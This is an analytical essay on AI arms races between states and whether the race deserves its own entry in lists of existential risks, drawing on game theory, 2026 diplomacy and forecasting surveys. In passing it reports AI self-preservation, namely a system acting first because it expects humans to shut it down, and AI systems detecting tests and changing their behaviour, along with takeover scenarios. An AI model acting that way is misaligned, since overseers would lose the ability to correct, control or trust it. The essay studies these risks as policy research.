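In an arms race, two or more states build up their forces in response to one another. The usual explanation is the security dilemma. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours can't be sure it won't attack, so they arm too, and all of them may end up poorer and no safer. If Norland buys a hundred missiles because it fears Velia, and Velia buys a hundred in reply, neither gains anything. This can happen even if neither country wanted a war.

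Researchers disagree about whether arms races lead to war. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships from 1897 and went to war in 1914. Brazil, Argentina and Chile had a smaller battleship race in the same period and did not fight one another. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads but never fought each other directly. Such cases are hard to interpret because states also arm when they already expect a war, which may partly explain any tendency for wars to follow arms races.

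The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that many arms races wasted money, damaged relations and made war more likely. But he thinks a state that only wants security can be right to race when attacking is easier than defending, when the state is declining and faces a rising rival, or when a new technology makes the weapons it leads in obsolete. Someone who expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence could find all three conditions in an AI race, because the attacker would have the advantage, the state that fell behind would be in decline, and the largest nuclear arsenals would lose much of their value. The theory of ordinary arms races therefore explains fairly well why governments might race for AI.

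### The nuclear race and the AI race

| Feature | Nuclear race | AI power race | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Protection from attack, and influence | Perhaps lasting dominance, and great wealth | Degree |
| Speed | Years between major advances | Perhaps months or weeks | Mostly degree |
| Counting a rival's strength | Hard at first, easier with satellites | Hard, because software matters as much as equipment | Degree |
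| Private companies | Worked for governments | Build and own the leading systems | Degree |
| Civilian value | Mainly electricity and medicine | Useful in almost any kind of work | Degree |
| Danger from the prize itself | Accidents | Accidents, and a system that pursues its own goals | Kind |

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not let it rule the world. Katzke and Futerman say superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power very suddenly and overcame existing nuclear deterrents. If the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems or interfere before the leader was too far ahead.

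A state might need a large lead in AI to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of AI capability, where a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one just below level 30. Such a lead would be hard to keep. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level can keep out the best-funded state spies. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had much stricter security than these companies and still leaked important information to the Soviet Union. Competitors can also train their own models on the answers a leading model gives to customers.

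The AI race may also be much faster, because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can help build its successors. This would make any agreement harder to maintain. Suppose Norland and Velia limit the size of their data centres, and better chips and algorithms double what each data centre can do every year. After five years, a data centre of the same size could do 32 times as much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call AI a moving target for this reason, and expect that developers will eventually be able to advance AI without very large data centres. Nuclear negotiators had a milder version of the problem, since a treaty that limited the number of missiles did not stop countries from making them more accurate.

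Counting weapons was difficult in the nuclear race too. In the 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had more bombers, and later more missiles, than the United States. Both beliefs were wrong, but they encouraged more spending on weapons. With AI, even an accurate count of a rival's chips would not reveal how good its software was.

Private companies have a larger role in an AI race than they had in earlier arms races. Shipyards profited from the battleship race but did not own the fleets, whereas AI companies own the most capable systems and have commercial reasons to hurry even if their governments do not. There are also more of them. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

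Restraint is harder with AI than with warheads because a country that gives up advanced AI may lose medical treatments and economic growth as well as a weapon. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy, and they say states have been able to verify treaties under these conditions. Their argument is more plausible for a secret military project than for a company that trains its most capable model to sell it.

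### A prize with goals of its own

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race for superintelligence: a rival might win, the race might start a war, and humans might lose control of AI. They consider the first two familiar from past arms races and the third new.

Nuclear weapons do nothing until someone uses them or an accident sets them off. Superintelligence could act without human orders, and Katzke and Futerman point out that this ability is part of what would make it useful to an army. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible security dilemma between people and AI. People might fear that the system was about to escape their control, and the system might expect them to shut it down. Each would then have a reason to act first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

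An engineered virus is a partial precedent. It can escape from a laboratory, spread without orders and kill the people who made it, but it can't make plans or deceive anyone. Another is the fear that an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the physicists involved, later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. But the scientists could calculate the danger in advance, and the laws of physics did not change when someone tested them. According to Rendall and colleagues, leading AI systems can often tell when people are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. The danger from AI could also return with each more capable system.

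An AI race differs from earlier arms races because Norland and Velia could both lose it without either attacking the other. The risk that both sides lose isn't new, since both could also have lost a nuclear war.

An AI power race may also differ in kind because it could lead to permanent tyranny. Obedient AI systems might replace the followers a dictator needs, which nuclear weapons can't do. Katzke and Futerman count this among their dangers. Rendall and colleagues mention that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home, but they do not include it among their three.

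### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman named their paper *The Manhattan Trap* after proposals for an American superintelligence programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They argue that two beliefs that someone needs in order to favour a race also imply that the race would be very dangerous. They don't try to estimate how dangerous AI is.

The first belief is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and act mainly to protect their own survival. Together, these beliefs give a lagging state a motive for preventive war.

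The belief in a decisive advantage also makes loss of control more worrying. A system that could defeat every army would be the worst one to lose control of. It would also have to be far ahead of every other AI system, including those of close rivals, and such a lead is more likely if AI improves suddenly. Researchers would then have little time to develop new ways of controlling it, and the old ways might not work on a system so much more capable.

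Someone can avoid the trap by doubting that the advantage would be decisive, but then has less reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, but to race if it expects the other to race. They illustrate this with the following payoffs.

| | Velia holds back | Velia races |
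|---|---|---|
| **Norland holds back** | 10 each | Norland 0, Velia 2 |
| **Norland races** | Norland 2, Velia 0 | 1 each |

If Norland gives probability p to Velia holding back, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better if p is more than one in nine, so Norland would need very little trust in Velia. But this result depends heavily on the invented payoffs. If the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 2, Norland would have to think Velia more likely than not to hold back.

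Another of their examples shows why a government might still race. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which the United States considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will accept the 10% risk. It will hold back only if something, such as a treaty it can verify, reduces the 20% to less than 10%. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are also optimistic about restraint, and contend in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

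### If the rival is certain to race

The best argument for racing is that one state's restraint may achieve very little. If Velia will race whatever Norland does, most of the danger will exist anyway. Norland would add only a little to that danger by racing, and would greatly reduce its own chance of being dominated by Velia. Supporters of racing add that researchers need advanced systems to study how to align them, and may even need those systems' help, so Norland might not learn much in the extra time it gained by slowing down.

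Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a state should race in that situation, because they think the situation is unrealistic. No state is certain to race, and a state that holds back makes its rivals less likely to race. They also point out that much of the work needed to prevent war or the misuse of AI is political. Better AI models can help with some of it, but legislatures and negotiators can't work arbitrarily fast.

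They also revise their payoff table, lowering the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because the winner might not gain dominance. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But in the revised table, racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races (1 instead of 0), so a cautious government would still race. Their case is stronger if the payoff for racing alone is below 3, which is plausible if a lone racer might also lose control of its AI. It would be stronger still if human extinction were much worse than domination by a rival, a possibility they mention but leave out of the table. The payoff for a mutual race could then fall below 0, and a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

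People had a similar disagreement during the Cold War about whether restraint would reassure the Soviet Union or give it an advantage. The possibility of losing control of AI changes the argument because it gives each state a reason to fear winning the race.

### Is anyone racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, doubts that China is in such a race. He concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They say much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. Some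 people who tell the story probably believe it.

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also thought that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. Low government spending is weaker evidence than it would have been in the nuclear race, because companies now pay for most of the work. Free models are better evidence, since a state that hoped to dominate through a secret lead would not want its companies to give their work away. But a state that was behind might welcome free models because they weaken the leader's position.

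Some evidence supports the other side. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News headline that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Talk is weaker evidence than a large secret project would be, although the lack of public evidence doesn't rule out such a project. The American evidence is clearer. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

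American policy has been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues note that the government loosened export rules to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Restricting sales is consistent with a race, because a racing state tries to slow its competitors, but a state might also do it just to keep the chips out of a rival's weapons.

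President Trump's talk of "superintelligence" is weak evidence that the government is trying to build AI far more capable than humans. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that month, he called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and said it would oppose "globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But Rediff explains that he and his officials use the word as a name for AI in general.

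The evidence suggests that the American government often talks about a race and sometimes acts as if it were in one, while the Chinese government's intentions are less clear. This is somewhat reassuring, but a race can begin by mistake if one state speeds up because it wrongly believes the other is already racing. American companies can also race one another even if China isn't racing, and the models of safety-cutting apply equally to them.

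### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed at a summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

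Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said neither side should have illusions about their differences on AI. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims of the talks as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and warning each other of serious incidents. The details of the channel for incident warnings were still unsettled when the leaders met, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

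After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff reports that the Chinese news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more broadly, as a call for both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders still disagreed about AI chips and export controls, and expected to meet again in December.

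If both sides kept humans involved, a "flash war" between automated systems would be less likely. But each side would find it hard to check whether the other's officers were making decisions or just approving whatever the software recommended. Norland and Velia could also meet all the aims that Mint lists and still race, because none of those aims would limit how capable AI systems become or how fast companies develop them.

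The talks don't settle whether a race exists, because rivals can cooperate while they compete. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not sign their first agreements to limit strategic weapons until 1972. During the Cold War, the United States also shared information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think countries could share ways to align AI for the same reason, since no state benefits if its rival loses control of superintelligence. Sharing would be easier than agreeing on limits because each state could do it alone, although some techniques that made AI safer might also make it more useful to a rival's army.

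### From new to separate

How new a danger is doesn't determine how we should classify it, so even a completely new kind of race might not need its own entry in a list of existential risks. Deaths from a new drug that caused heart attacks would still count as heart disease, while influenza, a very old disease, has its own entry in tables of causes of death.

The AI race differs most clearly from the nuclear race because humans might lose control of what they are racing to build. But lists of risks from AI usually have an entry for this already. In the first set of invented figures for Norland and Velia, the race was responsible for 4 of the 10 points under misaligned AI. Those points would still be counted there even if no earlier arms race had worked the same way. So the best evidence that the AI race is unique does little to show that it adds to the total risk.

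The AI race's similarities to earlier arms races could equally justify an entry on a list of existential risks. Someone who finds Bostrom's Type-2a class useful because it sorts dangers by the incentives behind them could list arms races as a source of existential risk, with battleships as a mild example and nuclear weapons and AI as more serious ones.

The differences between the AI race and the nuclear race would matter more in deciding whether the two should share that entry. A limit on data centres may become looser as software improves, whereas a limit on warheads stays roughly as strict from year to year. The winner of an AI race may also be unable to control the systems it has built, while nuclear weapons can be kept under guard. These are good reasons to study the two races separately, even if both belong in a table of risk factors.

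## What would a separate category change in practice?

Forecasters, foundations and governments use lists of risks for different purposes, so a separate entry for the AI power race might help some of them and mislead others. Forecasters want categories that do not overlap, while foundations and governments want to know what they could do about the danger.

### Surveys with no line for the race

In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance answered a survey about how AI might destroy humanity's future. They assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimated the probability of each of five scenarios and of some other scenario. Three of the five involved misaligned AI: a single hostile system takes over the world, many systems seek influence and eventually push humans aside, or systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about.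 The other two were war and the misuse of AI outside war.

"War" meant a catastrophe that people caused deliberately, with nuclear or other weapons, and that would not have happened without developments in AI. Velia's strike on Norland's data centres would fit if humanity never recovered from the war that followed. Norland's laboratory accident would come under one of the misalignment scenarios, and Norland's permanent rule would come under misuse. Endless competition might count as the pursuit of easy goals, or as something else.

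The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. Respondents disagreed a lot, and for every scenario at least one person put the chance at 70% or more. The typical respondent's confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey is also more than six years old, so it is better evidence of what researchers thought before ChatGPT than of where the danger lies now.

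We can't tell from the survey answers how much of the danger comes from racing. Two respondents might have given misaligned AI the same high figure, one because she expected companies to skip their tests and the other because he thought alignment would be too hard even for a company with no rivals. A separate category for the race could have distinguished them only if the first respondent had moved points to it from misaligned AI. The high figure for "other scenarios" suggests that the familiar categories left something out, but not that the missing part involved a race.

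### Deaths in a war over AI

Suppose Velia attacks with nuclear weapons because Norland is close to superintelligence, and the war kills billions of people. Forecasters might record those deaths under AI, nuclear war or both, depending on the wording of the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on such questions in 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. They also estimated the chances that AI and nuclear weapons would each kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median estimates for such a catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear weapons.

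Velia's war would clearly count as a nuclear catastrophe. It would also count as an AI catastrophe if "cause" includes giving a government a reason to attack. A reader who added 2.13% to 4% might therefore count some wars twice without knowing how many.

The institute's later wording is narrower. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) counts a fall in the population below 5,000 only if AI is "a proximate cause", meaning one close to the harm in the chain of events. In Velia's war, missiles kill people, and the AI project only explains why someone launched them. AI would probably not be a proximate cause unless AI systems took part in the fighting. But the wording allows more than one proximate cause, so forecasters could still disagree.

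The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" that kills more than a tenth of humanity, which seems to exclude the war. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel also considered a catastrophe of the same size from any source, which would include the war. The second question avoids the problem of classification, but you can't tell from the answer how much AI contributed.

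Forecasts from the group Samotsvety (2024) show how much the wording can matter. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years. The forecaster put the chance of AI killing at least a million people at 70% if superintelligence arrived in that time and 20% if it didn't, which implies an overall chance of 40%. The 70% includes wars fought with AI, but a comment elsewhere in the same set of forecasts expresses doubt about whether wars caused by AI belong under AI at all. If half of the overall 40% came from wars, another forecaster with the same expectations who left them out would report 20%.

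| Forecast | What counts | Velia's nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of researchers, 2020 | The way in which AI led to an existential catastrophe | War |
| Tournament, 2022 | Catastrophes that AI causes, and those that nuclear weapons cause | Nuclear weapons, and perhaps AI |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Near-extinction with AI as a proximate cause | Probably excluded |
| Forecasting Research Institute's later panel | Catastrophes directly caused by AI, and those from any source | Any source, but probably not AI |
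| Samotsvety | Deaths due to AI, and wars | War, and perhaps AI |

A separate category for the AI race would give these forecasters a third place to record the same war. They would do better to count each death under the weapon that caused it and note separately whether the war was about AI.

Overlap between categories does less harm when nobody intends to add up the figures. In a study that MIT researchers published in June 2026, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks from AI, including cyberattacks and the centralisation of power, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, as Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports. Those 18 figures add up to at least 180%, so the outcomes cannot all be mutually exclusive. An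 AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. Competition could go on a list like this even if it overlaps with other risks, because the sum of the figures has no useful meaning.

The MIT figures are weak evidence about existential risk, though, because the experts counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and humanity could recover from many such losses.

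### Asking what would happen without a race

Forecasters could put a figure on Ord's measure by estimating the chance of catastrophe with and without a race. They have answered questions of this kind before. After the 2022 tournament, some of the participants estimated the chance of human extinction again on the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The first figure in each pair was for extinction due to AI, while the second question did not specify a cause, so the comparison is a little loose.)

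A similar question about a race would need a definition that outsiders could check. For example, a race could count as under way if, by 2032, two governments each have a national project to build superintelligence and neither allows inspections. Forecasters would then estimate the chance of such a race, and the chance of an existential catastrophe with and without one. With the invented figures of 13% and 5% from earlier, the result would account for the race without counting it as another cause of death.

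McCaslin and colleagues have a method for finding which questions are worth asking. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, asking which events would change their minds about extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. They then scored each question by how much its answer could be expected to change a forecaster's estimate of that risk. A question about an event that would change the estimate completely still scores very low if the event is almost certain not to happen.

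Eight superforecasters did the scoring. On average, a question about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffective got 6.34% of the highest possible score. A question about restrictions on computing power, which McCaslin and colleagues took from an existing forecasting site for comparison, got 0.13%. Restricting computing power is one way to slow a race, so the second question's low score might look like evidence that slowing it would achieve little.

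But the score measures how informative a piece of news would be, not what a policy would accomplish. Suppose Norland and Velia restrict computing power because an AI system has done something terrifying. The restriction makes AI safer, but the reason for it suggests that AI is more dangerous than people thought. A forecaster who hears the news might not change her estimate, even if the restriction saved humanity. To estimate the effect of a race or a treaty, she would have to ask what would happen if only that changed. That question is harder, and nobody can check the answer afterwards. The scores are also rough because there are only eight forecasters.

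The definition of catastrophe also matters. Another of the institute's projects, in 2023, defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which the economy or the population stayed tiny for a million years. Norland's permanent dictatorship would not count if its economy and population did not collapse. A forecast using that definition would leave out one of the main things people fear from a power race, however carefully someone worded the question about the race.

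### Projects that fall between funders

Leaving the race off a list could do more harm if the list is used to choose which problems to work on. Suppose a foundation has separate budgets for AI safety, preventing war and protecting democracy. A group of diplomats asks it for $10 million for a project that would lower the chance of a race between Norland and Velia from 50% to 40%. Using the invented figures, the project would lower total existential risk by 0.8 percentage points: 0.5 from loss of control, 0.2 from war and 0.1 from tyranny.

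Each budget's manager will spend $10 million on any project that lowers her own risk by at least 0.6 points. All three turn the diplomats down because their project would lower each risk by less than that. The AI safety manager then funds a technical project that lowers her risk by 0.6 points, although the diplomats' project would have done a third more good for the same money.

Giving the race its own budget would solve this. The managers could also solve it without calling the race an existential risk, by meeting monthly to add up the benefits of projects that affect all their areas. The separate budget is probably more reliable, because it makes somebody responsible for finding such projects. But it would bring back double counting if the race manager reported a benefit of 0.8 points and the AI safety manager also claimed 0.5 of those 0.8 points.

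How much anyone can do about the race matters as much as where it appears on the list. The example assumes that the diplomats are very effective. If their project lowered the chance of a race by one point instead of ten, it would reduce existential risk by only 0.08 points, and all three managers would be right to refuse.

The career advisers at 80,000 Hours organise their work by problem. Their profiles on AI takeover, extreme power concentration, gradual disempowerment and great-power conflict together cover all four endings imagined for Norland and Velia. They discuss the race in the profile on great-power conflict, where they describe a circle in which countries race because they think powerful AI will give them an advantage, the race worsens tension between them, and the tension makes it harder for them to work together to reduce the risks from AI.

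That profile contains arguments for and against a separate entry. It describes war as much less neglected than some other problems, because thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on it. But it says the world badly needs experts who understand both geopolitics and the risks from advanced AI. Someone who read all the profiles could see this gap, but a student who thinks of herself as interested in AI may never open the one about war.

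The same profile suggests that working directly on the dangers of AI, biological weapons or nuclear weapons may be better than working on relations between great powers, which seem very hard to change. But it also notes that better relations could make several dangerous technologies safer at once, which is the argument the diplomats in the example would make to the foundation.

Researchers already study the race. About a fifth of the documents in MIT's AI Risk Repository mention competitive dynamics, and people also work on the subject under names such as arms control, AI governance and strategic stability. But these people may not know of one another, or may each handle only part of the problem. A separate category could bring their work together, though a conference or a shared reading list might do that too.

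People may rank risks differently by priority than by probability. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, yet they gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 between the risks. They gave nuclear weapons the largest share only in the survey after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was spending anything on these risks. A plausible explanation is that they thought AI had received too little money so far. By the same reasoning, a race could deserve its own budget even though it isn't counted separately when the probabilities are added up.

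### Rules for models and rules for rivals

Government risk lists tend to name hazards. RAND's 2024 assessment of catastrophic risks for the US government, for example, lists six, including AI and nuclear war. An official who started with those two headings would probably think of safety tests for AI and arms control for missiles. Velia's attack on Norland's data centres would be a nuclear war, but the agreement useful for preventing it would be about AI.

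A safety rule for AI models can be hard to keep without an agreement between rivals. Suppose Norland is two months ahead of Velia and passes a law requiring three months of safety tests. Velia has no such law, so it would finish a month before Norland, with an untested system. Norland's government would be under great pressure to waive the tests. If Velia adopted the same law and Norland could verify Velia's compliance, Norland would stay two months ahead and both systems would be safer.

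Tests can also fail to reduce some of the danger, or even increase it. If Norland proves that its superintelligence will reliably do what its government asks, Velia has less reason to fear an accident but more reason to fear conquest. A list like the EU's covers the dangerous capabilities of individual models, so it gives officials no reason to consider how a rival would see a safe system.

Several remedies target the rivalry itself. Norland and Velia could agree to slow down together, for instance by limiting the computing power used in any one training run and lowering the limit as software improves. Inspectors could count chips and monitor the electricity use of large data centres. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might eventually help monitor arms control agreements, although each side would have to trust the AI doing the monitoring.

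Limits on secrecy are more complicated, because in the race models, knowing a rival's exact position can encourage gambles. Inspectors could report only whether each state was keeping within the limit, not how capable its systems were. Nuclear scientists have built prototype devices that similarly confirm an object is a warhead without revealing its design.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but it could not do the same for the other two because they depend on how companies and countries act towards one another. Even coordination between companies may need a government's help, since competition law often forbids companies from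 agreeing to hold back their products.

President Trump disagreed about the need for new rules. He said that same month that a smart president was all anyone needed to rein in AI, according to a New York Times headline that Rendall and colleagues cite. They also quote his administration's aim to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race.

A separate entry for the race would not answer this objection. Trump's officials already talk about a race, and they fear that the United States might lose it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has also written of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". If such a government added "AI race" to its official list of risks, it might use the entry to justify spending more on data centres and testing less, while Amodei's readers could use the same entry to argue for a treaty.

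### Who gets the blame

Listing the race separately might also give careless developers an excuse. If Norland's accident killed a million people but humans regained control, the head of the company could tell the inquiry that any other company would have skipped the tests too, and point to a government list that includes "the AI race" as a cause of accidents. The company could then argue that responsibility for the race was so widely shared that perhaps no one was to blame for the deaths.

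Air accident investigators are fairly good at identifying both a person's mistake and the conditions that contributed to it. They may find that a tired pilot made a mistake and that the airline's schedule left pilots too little time to sleep. Naming the schedule gives the regulator a second thing to fix without excusing the pilot. An inquiry in Norland could likewise find that the company broke its own rules and that the government had rewarded it for finishing early.

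This works because the investigators record the mistake and the pressure separately. Moving Norland's accident from "misaligned AI" to "AI race" on a list would lose the finding about the mistake. Companies can also use the excuse that their competitors leave them no choice without any list.

### Does talk of a race encourage one?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing yet and advise the United States to avoid provoking a race. If they are right, officially listing a race as a separate risk could help to provoke one.

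The trust dilemma from the last section shows how naming the AI race as a threat could help start one. Suppose each country's payoff is 10 if both hold back, 9 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If Velia thinks there is a 60% chance that Norland will hold back, it expects 6 from restraint and 5.8 from racing, so it holds back. Norland's government then publishes a report that lists the AI race among the greatest threats to the nation. Norland may intend the report as a warning against racing, but Velia takes it as a sign that Norland is preparing to compete and lowers its estimate to 40%. Velia now expects 4 from restraint and 4.2 from racing, so it races.

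The effect could be much smaller in practice. Velia's spies would also look at Norland's budgets, chip orders and hiring, which reveal more than a heading in a report. If trust were higher at the start, or if the gain from racing alone were smaller, the same report would change nothing. It is also hard to tell from history how much rhetoric matters, because governments that already intend to compete have more reason to talk about competition. Mistaken counts of Soviet missiles did encourage American spending, but those were claims about a rival's weapons, not an entry in a list of risks.

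Staying silent about a race would also have drawbacks. Politicians and companies would keep talking about one, and the people who think it dangerous would have no short name for what they want to prevent. Rendall and colleagues, for example, argue against an AI race and use the phrase "AI race" in their paper's title.

The effect of a separate category depends largely on who publishes the list and what the entry says. A philosopher's taxonomy is unlikely to alarm Velia's generals, but Norland's national risk register might, particularly if it names the risk as Velia getting superintelligence first. Norland could reduce this danger by writing instead that either state might release an untested system or attack out of fear, and by inviting Velia to publish the same entry.
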